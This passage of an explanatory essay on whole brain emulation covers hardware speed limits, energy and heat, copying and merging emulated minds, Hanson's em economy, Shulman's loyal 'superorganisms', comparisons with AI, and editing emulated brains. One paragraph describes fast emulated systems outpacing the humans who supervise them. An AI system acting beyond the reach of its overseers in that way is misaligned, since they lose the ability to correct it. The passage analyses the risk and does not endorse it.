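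With present equipment, network delays matter more than the speed of light. Senk and colleagues put the delay at 0.5 microseconds for a modern network link and 5 microseconds for an older one. At 1,000 times biological speed, a 0.1-millisecond step lasts 100 nanoseconds, so even the modern link delivers a message five steps after it was sent. This delay is acceptable if every spike takes at least five steps to have an effect. In the fly model, spikes take effect after 1.8 milliseconds, or 1.8 microseconds at this speed. The modern link could deliver them in time, leaving 1.3 microseconds to compute 18 steps. At a million times biological speed, a step lasts 0.1 nanoseconds, which is shorter than one cycle of a 2-gigahertz clock.

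GPUs add a further delay, because starting a routine on one takes at least 2.5 microseconds. A leading simulator starts four routines in every step, and Senk and colleagues calculate that this delay alone limits the simulator to about 10 times the speed of a biological brain.

### Electricity and heat

If a model uses E joules for each second of brain time, running it S times faster takes a power of

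P = E × S

The H100 example used 22 megajoules per second of brain time. *NeuroRing* (2026) lists a recent single-chip run of the cortical patch that used 21 nanojoules each time a spike reached a synapse. At that rate, a human brain with 8 × 10^14 such events a second would need about 17 megajoules per second of brain time, so 20 is a reasonable round figure. The copy would draw 20 gigawatts at 1,000 times life speed, about a sixtieth of US generating capacity, and 20 terawatts at a million times, or 17 times that capacity. The electricity for one subjective year costs about $18 million at any speed, but at 1,000 times life speed the owner pays for a thousand of those years every calendar year.

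The first few multiples of speed could be cheaper. Storing the synapses takes about five times as many H100s as reading them in real time, so a machine large enough to store them might run five times faster than real time if the links between its chips could keep up. On his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that very slow copies cost more per subjective second because the hardware has to store the whole mind however slowly it runs. He expects cost to rise in proportion to speed until perhaps a million times life speed, and more steeply beyond that.

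That estimate assumes ample energy and cooling, but the size limit makes cooling much harder. All the heat has to leave through the machine's surface. Power rises in proportion to S, while the surface area of the largest allowable machine shrinks in proportion to 1/S², so the heat crossing each square metre rises in proportion to S³. At 1,000 times life speed, a ball one kilometre across would give off about 6 kilowatts per square metre, several times the strength of full sunlight. A cooling system could handle that. At a million times life speed, the heat per square metre would be a billion times higher, and no material could withstand it.

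Much more efficient hardware could change this. At the Landauer limit, the event-driven example would need only 2 milliwatts in real time and 2 kilowatts at a million times life speed. A metre-wide machine could easily shed that much heat. Physics therefore does not rule out a copy this fast if simple neuron models are enough, but today's hardware uses about 10 billion times too much energy.

### Networks that already run faster than life

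The cortex model that Senk and colleagues discuss has become a standard test of simulation speed. It represents the neurons beneath one square millimetre of the brain's surface. *Simulating the Cortical Microcircuit Significantly Faster Than Real Time* gives its size as about 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. When the model came out in 2014, computers needed several minutes to simulate one second of its activity.

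| Year | Hardware | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | One GPU | 0.5 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker | 1 |
| 2021 | One GPU | 1.4 |
| 2022 | IBM INC-3000, with chips that users can rewire | 4 |
| 2023 | One newer GPU | 3.7 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 boards with rewirable chips | 20 |

*neuroAIx-Framework* (Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues, 2023) reported the fastest of these runs. BrainScaleS gives each neuron its own analogue circuit on a single silicon wafer. It is 500 times faster, running at 10,000 times the speed of a living brain, but so far the wafer can hold only a reduced version of the patch.

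The full patch has about a millionth as many neurons as a human brain. The large runs described earlier were all at least 15 times slower than real time, and Senk and colleagues describe a model of the macaque's visual cortex, made of 32 adapted patches, as still far from real time. The patch is also easier to simulate than a copied brain would be. A program can pass the test using the same strength for all the synapses of a population, and the INC-3000 run did not store the wiring. A copy of a particular brain could use neither shortcut, and simulating long-term learning would slow down even the patch.

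Extrapolating from past results, Senk and colleagues think it would be hard to run the patch at 10 times biological speed on conventional processors without better algorithms, but that specialised digital hardware could plausibly reach 100 times. These results come nowhere near showing that a whole human brain could run at 1,000 times biological speed.

### What a faster mind would gain

If every part of a model speeds up equally, the copy notices no change in its own thinking, but the outside world seems to slow down. Sotala points out that even a 10% speed advantage gives a mind more than an extra month each year. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) states that an emulation running at 10,000 times life speed could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and that at a million times it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. The same passage says the emulation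 would watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours. This is a slight exaggeration, because a cup falls one metre in 0.45 seconds, or 75 minutes for a mind at 10,000 times life speed.

Speed is most useful for reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. Bostrom estimates that anything a brain does in under a second uses at most about a hundred steps in sequence. At 1,000 times life speed, 100,000 steps would fit into that second. Adding processors does not have the same effect. By Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites, if a fraction f of a task can be split among n processors, the task runs faster by a factor of

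1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 90% of a task can be split among processors, even an unlimited number of them makes it only 10 times faster. A faster mind also speeds up the remaining 10%.

A faster copy would not be any cleverer than the original. Its working memory would be no larger, and it probably could not solve a problem that the original could not have solved in a thousand years.

### Waiting for experiments, machines and people

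Amdahl's law also applies to projects that involve waiting. If thinking takes up 90% of a research project and experiments the other 10%, a mind at 1,000 times life speed finishes 9.9 times sooner. At a million times life speed, it finishes only 10 times sooner. For a mind at 1,000 times life speed, a cell culture that needs a day to grow would take 2.7 subjective years, and a computer program that runs for a minute would take almost 17 subjective hours. The copy could pause or slow down while waiting to save electricity, but the project would take just as long.

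In what Sotala calls the "speed explosion", fast digital researchers design faster computers, move onto them and design the next generation sooner. The main weakness of this idea is that building the computers would not speed up along with the researchers' thinking. Suppose the first design takes two years and each generation doubles the researchers' speed. The design times are then two years, one year, six months and so on, for a total of less than four years. If building each generation takes another year, however, ten generations take about 14 years. Hanson likewise argues that fast minds would add little to economic growth. He expects an economy of emulations to grow quickly mainly because factories could produce workers as fast as they produce other equipment.

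A fast emulation would also find it awkward to deal directly with the physical world. Sandberg notes that fast sensors pick up a dim, noisy signal. A camera taking 1,000 times as many pictures a second collects a thousandth of the light in each, which makes random variation about 32 times larger relative to the signal. Motors respond slowly, and large ones more slowly than small ones. Hanson suggests that faster emulations would want smaller bodies, about a millimetre tall at 1,000 times human speed.

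### Minds at different speeds

Hanson expects 1,000 times human speed to be typical for ems. At that speed, a reaction time of a tenth of a second shrinks to 100 microseconds, in which light can travel 15 kilometres and back. Ems could therefore meet comfortably in virtual reality within a single city but not between distant cities. Hanson also predicts that speeds would cluster at a few standard levels, each about eight times faster than the last, because ems who often talk to each other would choose similar speeds.

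Managers would run fastest, because a fast mind can coordinate more tasks and prepare its arguments while its opponents are still speaking. One very fast programmer might write a large program alone, even though specialists would be more skilled at some parts of it. Subordinates could move to faster hardware for meetings with the boss. Hanson adds on Overcoming Bias that ems would be tempted to sleep and relax at high speed, to spend less time away from work.

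These predictions follow from his assumption that an em costs little more per subjective hour to run fast than to run slowly. That may be true of future hardware. On today's hardware, a single em running at the speed he considers typical would use about $18 billion of electricity a year, which very few jobs would justify.

Sandberg's paper is about fast computation in general, but much of it applies to emulated minds. In any exchange, the slowest participant sets the pace, so fast systems have a reason to deal mostly with each other and avoid people. People may then lose control of processes they cannot follow. If a human committee met weekly to supervise an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, the emulation would have 19 subjective years between meetings. Sandberg also warns that fast decisions need not be good ones, since evidence still arrives at the speed of the outside world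 and a mind that acts sooner has less of it to use.

A faster emulation would also age sooner in calendar time. Sandberg argues that a person or an organisation can absorb only so much change before losing its identity, and that faster processing brings that limit sooner. Hanson expects ems to become too inflexible to compete with younger ones within a few subjective centuries, which an em running at 1,000 times human speed would live through in months. Errors from an inaccurate learning rule would also build up faster by the same factor, leaving operators little time to notice them.

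### The estimate of 10 bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For example, an expert typist produces two words a second, or about ten characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. The calculation ignores how hard the typist strikes the keys because that doesn't change the text.

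Slow fingers do not seem to be the reason people process information so slowly. In one contest, players memorise a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solve it blindfolded. A cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. A record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. Rates for other activities range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. The light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second.

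Zheng and Meister link the low figure to people following only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. A realistic model of a simple decision needs only 2,000 neurons, so a shortage of neurons does not explain this limit. Zheng and Meister suggest that people may think this way because their brains descend from brains that evolved to steer a body, which can be in only one place at a time.

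The estimate depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites estimates that speech carries about 39 bits a second when measured by its sounds and about 13 when measured by its words. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk would give a "vastly higher" rate, although he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Jiang objects that the measure covers only top-level choices. It counts the decision to turn one face of a cube, but not gripping the cube, coordinating many muscles or correcting the movement by touch. Jiang considers it an open question whether the brain also contains a faster inner stream of plans or meanings. The estimate is therefore good evidence of how quickly people make deliberate choices, but much weaker evidence of how much thinking each choice involves.

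### Whether a faster copy would keep the same ratio

In a uniformly faster emulation, perception, thought and action all speed up by the same factor. At 1,000 times biological speed, the emulation would make choices at about 10,000 bits a second by an outside clock, but still at about 10 bits per subjective second. It would also still consider chess moves one at a time.

An emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human brain would need its input 1,000 times faster. Matching the capacity of one eye at that speed would take 1.6 trillion bits a second, so a detailed virtual world could take a lot of computing power to run. An emulation that mostly read text or worked on mathematics would need far less data.

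The ratio would change if the copy had to speak to people at normal speed. Ten bits of speech would then take 1,000 subjective seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, so speech would be a real bottleneck for the copy. Zheng and Meister call it an illusion that people think much faster than they can express themselves. They named the illusion after Elon Musk, who wants to remove this supposed bottleneck with brain implants.

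A human-sized robot body would cause more serious trouble. Jiang argues that the timing of the brain may have evolved to suit the speed of muscles, so a brain that formed intentions much faster than its body could carry them out would need to be organised differently. A copy whose virtual body speeds up along with its brain would avoid this problem, because their relative timing stays the same. But if the copy controlled a robot while running at 1,000 times life speed, a half-second arm movement would seem to take more than eight minutes, and the circuits that correct movements in progress would receive their feedback far too late. The copy would have to slow down to use the robot as a person uses a body, or leave the details of movement to a separate controller.

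## Running many copies of one brain

According to Sotala, it takes nine months of pregnancy and then two or three decades before a person can do productive work, and the first 18 years cost $216,000 to $252,000 in the United States. Once an emulation has learned a trade, its operator can copy the data to another machine, and the copy starts work knowing everything the original knew.

### Saving, pausing and copying a mind

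At any moment, an emulated brain is a list of numbers giving the strength of every synapse, the voltage of every neuron and the spikes travelling between neurons. An operator can pause the mind by stopping the program between two time steps, and the mind will notice no gap when the program resumes. Loading the same list onto several machines creates several minds, which stay identical only while they receive the same input and the same random numbers. The voltages in Nolte's simulated cortex diverged within 20 milliseconds, though emulated copies' memories and character would stay similar for much longer.

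Synapses take up nearly all the space in a saved state. At 25 bytes each, the figure used earlier, 10^14 synapses fill 2.5 petabytes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 assessment by the pseudonymous writer djbinder, estimates about 2 petabytes, based on 100 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses. The neurons add less than 1%. A running copy that can learn needs 3 to 5 petabytes, because the program also has to track how each synapse is changing.

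Sending an emulation's 2.5-petabyte state over a single 400-gigabit-per-second link takes about 14 hours. If the state is already spread over 31,000 chips and each has its own such link, every chip can send its 80 gigabytes in under two seconds. The number of copies can double in each round, so one emulation could become 100,000 in 17 rounds. Even at 14 hours a round, that would take about ten days, provided the machines were ready.

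Saved states also serve as backups, and Hanson expects emulations to be able to afford one at least every five subjective minutes. Cloud storage now costs about $20 per terabyte a month, so one full state would cost $50,000 a month to keep, and the 12 backups from a subjective hour would cost $600,000 a month. Operators would probably save only the synapses that had changed since the last backup.

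### How many copies a gigawatt could run

For most machines, the earlier estimates for simple neuron models on present hardware were 2 to 22 megawatts, so 10 megawatts is a reasonable round figure for one copy. Running a copy on 10 kilowatts would require hardware a thousand times more efficient, and a copy that ran on 20 watts would use as much power as a living brain. The table shows what a one-gigawatt data centre could run in each case, assuming that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and each copy needs 2.5 petabytes.

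| Power per copy | Copies running at life speed | Electricity per copy, per hour | Memory for all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megawatts | 100 | $1,000 | 0.25 exabytes |
| 10 kilowatts | 100,000 | $1 | 250 exabytes |
| 20 watts | 50 million | 0.2 cents | 125,000 exabytes |

The data centre could run about as many copies as a small firm has staff if each copy used 10 megawatts, or about as many as Spain has people if each used 20 watts. A second data centre would double the number without anyone having to be born or educated, so the size of the workforce would depend on how fast people could build power stations and computers. The owner could also run fewer copies at higher speed, since 100 copies at 1,000 times human speed use as much electricity as 100,000 at human speed.

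Memory could become the tighter limit. Fifty million separate copies would need about eight times the world's digital storage in 2025. Copies of one brain start with identical synapses, so in storage they could share one master file and save only their differences from it. But each running copy would still need quick access to its own synapses.

The supply of chips currently limits how many copies could run. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a central estimate of 20,000 H100s for one emulation and cites a forecast that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. All of those chips could run 2,000 emulations, and 1% of them could run 20.

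### Why wages would fall towards the cost of a copy

Hanson explained the economics in 1994 with the example of an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. When someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees if the copy could earn enough to make its life worth living, even if it first had to repay a loan for its hardware. While contract lawyers earn more than that minimum, she has reason to accept further offers, and each new copy adds competition and pushes the wage down. One willing lawyer is enough to drive the wage down to that minimum, even if other uploads refuse to be copied.

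In *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicts that almost all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its supporting services. He assumes that by then companies have scanned 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds. Economists call such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to subsistence when population can grow faster than output. A writer at Econlib calls Malthus's model a "colossal failure" for biological humans in recent centuries but accepts that it would apply to minds that people can copy like software.

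Subsistence would be less harsh for an emulation than for a peasant, since a program need not feel hunger or fall ill. Total wealth would also grow quickly. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson said that all humans would have to retire but would be rich as a group. Anyone who lived on wages and owned nothing would be in trouble, so he recommended that people acquire assets or insurance in advance.

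All this requires a copy to cost less than the worker it replaces. At $2 per chip per hour, renting 20,000 H100s costs $40,000 an hour, about 200 times the rate of a senior professional at $200 an hour, so no law firm would use them for contract work. If a copy ran on 10 kilowatts, its electricity would cost only a dollar an hour, and if the chips were similarly cheap, Hanson's argument would apply in full.

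Copying would also reward small differences in ability. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, point out that if the best worker in a field is 0.1% better than the next best and agrees to unlimited copying, employers might copy only that worker. Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of a few hundred people. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) objects that employers would then pick the most "robot-like" humans, workaholics who serve without complaint, and that most details of emulated life would be roughly the opposite of what Hanson describes. The objection is convincing for routine work, but where a job needs initiative or argument, an employer who copied only docile people would lose business to one who did not.

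### Groups of copies that share their aims

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Shulman calls such a group a superorganism. Its main advantage is that it can delete members freely. To avoid fatigue, it might start a copy for each short task from a snapshot of a worker at peak performance, then delete the copy when the task is done. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold for work that takes less than an hour. Hanson, who calls such short-lived copies spurs, puts the saving at a factor of two or three and notes that they give up the chance to learn from the task.

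Deletion would also help keep a group loyal. The group could test one saved version exhaustively, in staged situations and by inspecting its software, and then use only copies of that version. Deleting each copy after a short time and replacing it with a fresh one would prevent its values from drifting. A government could staff its police and army this way, and two governments that distrusted each other could enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams whose loyalties both had checked. Shulman warns that the same method could make a dictatorship permanent.

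He expects such groups to spread because even a modest advantage lets one group outbid everyone else for computers when wages barely cover the cost of hardware. They might also have an advantage in war. Suppose a country could destroy its rival by striking first but would lose 90% of its own population in retaliation. Self-interested people would not take that risk, but a superorganism could treat the loss as routine and replace its members.

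**Accepting deletion.** The argument depends on copies agreeing to be deleted. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. But the question involved only one successor, whereas a copy facing deletion has to accept that other copies will live on without its latest memories. Hanson thinks emulations would see deletion as choosing not to remember part of their lives. Some people might agree beforehand but change their minds when the time came, since a copy made for one afternoon fears death as much as the original does.

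In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky (2021) suggests that temporary copies could retire to a pleasant virtual life at very low speed, which would use little computing power. But storing each retired copy would cost about $50,000 a month at present prices, even if it never ran, so an employer who created one every day would have a strong financial reason to delete them instead.

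**Shared blind spots.** A thousand copies of one adviser are worth much less than a thousand different advisers, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two copies, averaging the opinions of n copies reduces the variance of the error to

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

times that of a single copy. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand copies do about as well as two independent people. Anyone who found an argument that misled one copy could also mislead most of the others. Hanson acknowledged in 1994 that large families of copies might do badly in creative trades, though he thought standardised workers could build a reputation more easily in a field like contract law.

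**Divergence.** In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that a group which keeps returning to one saved version loses much of what its members learn. Copies that work on different tasks adapt to them, and the version that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Checking a large group for changes in values could also be expensive. He thinks contracts would bring most of the benefits that Shulman describes, because an emulation can agree, before it is copied, on how long the copy will run and what resources it will have. He expects workers copied from one highly trained emulation to co-ordinate somewhat better than strangers, but sees no reason for such groups to grow until they run a whole civilisation.

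Hanson's reply is a strong argument against the idea that copying naturally leads to a single world power. It is weaker against smaller groups, because a contract does not make a copy willing to end when its time is up. An employer would still have to select for that willingness or use force.

### Why copies could not simply merge their memories

Many of these problems would disappear if copies could pool what they had learned. A thousand copies could each read a different book, and by evening every copy would know what was in all thousand. In the passage that AI Impacts reprinted, Bostrom describes a billion copies of an AI program doing something like this every hour. He concedes that the first emulations could not do this, because brains have no common format for memories. A memory is a pattern of changes across many synapses, and what each change means depends on everything else the brain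 has learned.

Two copies of the same brain would be easier to merge than the brains of two strangers, since each neuron in one copy has a counterpart in the other. An engineer could list the synapses that had changed in each copy since they separated and add both sets of changes to the original. If a day's experience altered a random 1% of synapses, only one synapse in 10,000 would have changed in both copies. With a thousand copies, each synapse would have ten competing changes on average. The real overlap would be larger, because copies of one person doing similar work would tend to alter the same synapses. Changes that are harmless separately could also combine to make a circuit too excitable or blur two memories into one.

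Merging copies successfully would therefore require a theory of how brains store knowledge, which the makers of the first emulations may not have. They could test merging methods on copies and discard the failures, but this would raise the moral problems already mentioned for other experiments of this kind.

Sotala and Valpola suggest linking minds instead of editing their synapses. The two halves of a human brain are joined by 200 to 250 million axons, and Sotala and Valpola estimate that joining two people would take at least millions of connections. In software, a connection between two emulated brains is no harder to add than one within a single brain. The brains would still have to learn what each other's signals mean, which they expect to take days at the very least and more likely months or years. They propose that each mind first learn to use a standard artificial extension of its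 cortex. Two minds that had learned this could then exchange thoughts immediately, as strangers can talk if they share a language.

Directly linked brains would probably have a single focus of attention, as the halves of a healthy brain do, so a pair of copies could no longer work on two things at once. To avoid this, the extension would have to keep several trains of thought separate while storing their memories together. Some minds would also refuse to merge because they had secrets to protect, wanted to preserve their identity or distrusted the other side. Early copies would therefore share knowledge mostly by talking and writing, as colleagues do. For skills that many copies need, it would be easier to train one emulation and then copy it.

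### Emulations compared with AI

Hanson's scenario depends on his assumption that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human-level ability when emulations arrived. Emulations would then be the best available substitute for human workers for a long time. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, while nobody has emulated even a worm, so the order he assumed has almost certainly been reversed.

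*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* concludes that emulations are unlikely to affect when advanced AI arrives. It quotes Schons, who guesses that the first human emulation could come by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but could be delayed by 20 to 50 years. Superhuman AI could shorten the work, but neurons grown for experiments would still take one to three months to mature, and a laboratory would still have to test its method on a mouse before destroying a human brain. The paper estimates that the work would then take about six months in total if everything goes well, but probably more than a year.

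Emulations compare even less favourably on cost. An emulation running at up to five times life speed would produce an hour of human work for $8,000 to $40,000. A leading AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, about a millionth of what the emulation would cost. The chips for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of such a model.

These figures may understate what emulation would require, because the estimate of 20,000 chips assumes that engineers can remove many of the weakest synapses without harm, and nobody has shown that they can. If those synapses have to stay, the assessment's estimate rises to about 40,000 chips and $80,000 an hour. Cheaper hardware would not close the gap with AI, since AI runs on the same hardware and its designers can leave out whatever a task does not need. Engineers might train a smaller network to imitate an emulation, but it is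 unclear whether the imitation would stay faithful to the person over months or years.

Hanson's wage argument may still matter with AI in place of emulations. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, and finds that wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce what a worker does. This need not make people poor. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo as saying that average wages would be higher than before if computing power and human skill were the only scarce resources. Labour's share of total income still falls towards zero in Restrepo's model, whereas Hanson expects it to rise in an economy of emulations because their earnings count as wages.

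The assessment lists four possible advantages of emulations over AI. An emulation is a specific person, with that person's expertise. It has human values from the start, its abilities have known limits, and people might trust it for social or political reasons. Djbinder finds the last two unconvincing, because engineers can build limits into an AI more easily and living humans can supervise it at far lower cost. Human values are a better reason, but an emulation would have them only if the copy were accurate. If its learning rules were slightly wrong, the emulation might be "effectively drunk or insane".

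Djbinder thinks the case for emulations is strongest if the world halts AI development because of its dangers, which would give laboratories time to copy trusted people and have the copies work on the problem. Djbinder estimates a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for this and, if so, a 10% chance that such a halt would be politically possible, or 1% overall. Both numbers are guesses. The assessment also doesn't consider the longer-term role of emulations, and its cost comparison matters little to people who want to be emulated so that they can go on living. Their obstacle is the price itself, about $350 million a year at $40,000 an hour.

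## Redesigning an emulated brain

Running an emulated brain faster or copying it does not make it cleverer than the person it came from. Making it cleverer requires changing its design. Such changes are easy to try in software, because every threshold, synapse and delay is a number in a file, but their effects on the person are much harder to predict.

### Trying a change and undoing it

An operator could test a change to an emulated brain by altering one parameter in one of two copies and giving both the same tasks. A doctor cannot make this comparison with a patient who takes a drug, and so cannot know how that patient would have done without it. Even unedited copies soon diverge, so the operator would have to compare groups of edited and unedited copies.

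Suppose an edit raises a person's IQ score by one point. Scores have a standard deviation of 15 points between people, so an ordinary trial would need about 3,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. One person's scores vary much less from test to test, with a standard deviation of perhaps 5 points, so a trial on copies of one person would need only 400 in each group. If each copy used 10 megawatts, a one-gigawatt data centre could run all 800 through a three-hour test in a day, and the electricity would cost $2.4 million. The result would apply only to that person, and finding side effects that take years to appear would require running the copies for years.

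An operator could undo an edit by reloading a state saved beforehand, but the mind would lose everything it had learned since. Resetting only the edited parameter would keep those memories, but the synapses that had changed in the meantime would keep their new strengths, so the mind would not go back to exactly what it was.

### Excitability, ageing and working memory

The simplest edit changes how readily a group of neurons fires. Bostrom, in a list reprinted by AI Impacts, gives this as an example of an experiment that is easy in an emulation and very difficult in a living brain. Sotala points out that an upload could also imitate the effects of drugs. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) write that stimulants such as methylphenidate help people concentrate but reduce a more relaxed kind of thinking that takes in the surroundings. A pill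 spreads through the whole body and takes hours to wear off, whereas an operator could alter the same receptors in only one region of an emulated brain and reverse the change at once.

An emulated brain needs no edit to keep its cells from ageing, but reversing the ageing that happened before the scan is harder. An engineer could give the neurons the electrical properties of younger cells, but that would not restore memories whose synapses had disappeared. Some mental ageing may also come from learning. If experience gradually makes a mind inflexible, as Hanson expects, preventing this would require a different learning rule, which might also make the mind forget more.

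Enlarging working memory is harder still, because neuroscientists disagree about what limits it. In 1995 John Lisman and Marco Idiart proposed that the brain holds each item in a separate cycle of a fast rhythm, and that all the items must fit within one cycle of a slower rhythm. With 40 fast cycles and 6 slow ones a second, six or seven items fit. To double that number, an engineer would have to speed up the fast rhythm or slow down the slower one, and the brain probably uses both for other purposes. Other researchers think that items interfere with each other because they share neurons, in which case the engineer would need to reduce that overlap. An edit based on the wrong theory might do nothing or damage attention.

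Bostrom suggests that a mind with more working memory might intuitively grasp complex relationships that people must work through step by step. But a bigger brain does not guarantee a bigger working memory. *Beyond scaling* (Werbos and Wack, 2026), a review of how brains differ between species, cites an experiment in which a chimpanzee called Ayumu beat untrained adult humans at remembering sequences of numerals, even though a human brain is about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's.

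### Why a larger brain needs so much wiring

Bostrom's other example of an easy experiment is adding neurons to one area of the cortex. In a living animal, the skull limits how many will fit, and a human baby's head also has to pass through the birth canal, which is narrow because people walk upright. Even without these limits, a brain made of cells would have trouble connecting the extra neurons.

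Werbos and Wack explain the difficulty geometrically. The grey matter of the cortex is a sheet 2 to 4 millimetres thick, and the long axons of the white matter run through the space beneath it. As the sheet grows, the axons must become longer and more numerous. They cite a comparison of 59 mammals in which the volume of white matter grew as the volume of grey matter to the power of 1.23, so doubling the grey matter would multiply the white matter by about 2.3. White matter has less than 7% of the volume of grey matter in the smallest insect-eating mammals, but nearly 80% in whales and elephants.

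*White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* reports that a single exponent hides large differences between groups of animals. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* (Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel, 2013) found that white matter grew as the number of cortical neurons to the power of 2.01 in rodents but only 1.08 in primates. Doubling the neurons would quadruple a rodent's white matter but only roughly double a primate's. The margin of error for the primate exponent, 0.84 to 1.32, includes 1, so primate white matter may grow in direct proportion to the number of neurons. Primates appear to limit their wiring by connecting a smaller share of their neurons over long distances.

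Long wiring also delays signals, and thicker axons do not solve the problem. Wen and Chklovskii (2005), in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, showed why with a simple model. Each of N neurons sends one axon of diameter D across a brain of width L. If these axons make up most of the brain's volume, then

L³ ≈ N × L × D², so L ≈ D√N

An axon insulated with myelin carries signals at a speed of B × D, where B is about 5 metres a second per micrometre of diameter. A signal therefore crosses the brain in

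T ≈ L / (B × D) ≈ √N / B

Axon diameter cancels out, because thicker axons carry signals faster but push neurons further apart. The delay is about 0.6 milliseconds for the 10 million neurons of a mouse's cortex and 20 milliseconds for the roughly 10 billion of a human's. Doubling the number of neurons lengthens the delay by 41%. These estimates are accurate only to within a factor of ten. However, the human figure is close to measured delays between the two halves of the brain, which Werbos and Wack put at between a few milliseconds and more than 15.

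The model assumes that long-distance connections are sparse. If every neuron in the human cortex connected directly to every other, signals would take several seconds to cross the cortex. Wen and Chklovskii calculate that only about 10,000 neurons, roughly one column of cortex, can be fully interconnected with delays of around a millisecond.

Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, argues that these constraints set an upper limit on biological intelligence. White matter makes up 9% of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35% of a human's. He projects that it would fill about half of a 3,000-cubic-centimetre primate brain. He expects processing capacity to peak at around 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the human size, and efficiency to fall beyond that. No primate has a brain close to that size, so the position of the peak is a rough extrapolation.

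### Adding neurons in software

An emulated axon takes up no space, and a designer could give a new long-distance connection a delay of 2 milliseconds even if the signal would take 20 in tissue. The wiring still uses computer memory and adds traffic between chips.

| Limit in tissue | What happens to it in an emulation |
|---|---|
| Size of the skull and birth canal | Disappears |
| Thickness of axons | Disappears, since axons have no volume |
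| Signal delay | Becomes adjustable, if the chips can deliver spikes in time |
| Volume of wiring | Returns as memory for synapses and traffic between chips |

Suppose an engineer adds a billion neurons to the cortex, an increase of about 6%, and gives each one 10,000 synapses. That makes 10^13 new synapses, a tenth of the number in the earlier worked example of a human brain. At 25 bytes each, they would need 250 terabytes of memory. Storing them would take about 3,100 more H100 chips, which would draw 2 megawatts. In a body, the same neurons might need only a few extra kilocalories a day.

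The computing resources needed grow in proportion to the number of neurons as long as each has the same number of synapses. If each neuron stayed connected to the same share of the brain, doubling the neurons would quadruple the synapses. Designers would probably have to keep long-distance connections sparse, as they are in primate brains. Werbos and Wack point to the same problem in large language models that compare every piece of a text with every other, because the computation grows with the square of the text's length.

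Shorter delays are not always better, because the existing circuits developed with the original delays. The brain relies on precisely timed signals to detect a 10-microsecond difference in when a sound reaches each ear. Werbos and Wack argue that bad timing makes intelligence fail, not just slow down. Their explanation, that the cortex alternates between computing forwards and sending corrections backwards, still needs testing in other brain areas and species. Even so, an engineer would be wise to give new connections delays similar to those of their neighbours.

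The engineer also has to decide what to connect the new neurons to. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) describes a cautious method for enlarging an artificial neural network. It duplicates some of the units and divides the strength of their outgoing connections between the duplicates, so that the larger network at first gives the same answers as the smaller one. If an engineer tried this with emulated neurons, the person would notice little at first. Any benefit would come later, as the duplicates learned different things, which would require an accurate learning rule and perhaps years of subjective time.

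### New modules and fast serial computing

People see effortlessly but find geometry hard, because the brain has specialised circuits for vision and none for geometry. Bostrom and Sotala both suggest adding new specialised circuits. Sotala describes a "codic cortex" for computer code, which would recognise that two differently written programs use the same method, much as the visual system recognises a blue object as blue in yellow or red light.

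The designer of such a module would have to know which features of code matter and how to present them to the rest of the brain. Learning can achieve something similar without a designer. Werbos and Wack cite a study in which six months of reading lessons changed the white matter of previously illiterate adults and reorganised deeper structures that scientists had thought were fixed in childhood. An emulation with working plasticity could develop skills this way, and its operator could then copy them.

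Bostrom also proposes combining the brain's parallel processing with fast serial computing, in which each step depends on the last. The simplest version would connect emulated neurons to an ordinary program, such as a calculator or a database. The program would need no redesign, but the brain would have to learn what the program's signals meant. An emulation could also use the program through a virtual screen and keyboard, so a direct connection would help mainly with tasks that require exchanging a lot of information quickly.

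### Whether larger brains think better

Brain volume and intelligence are positively but weakly correlated among people. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* gives four estimates of this relationship. The square of the correlation is the share of variation in intelligence that brain volume explains.

| Sample | Correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| More than 8,000 people from many studies | 0.24 | 6% |
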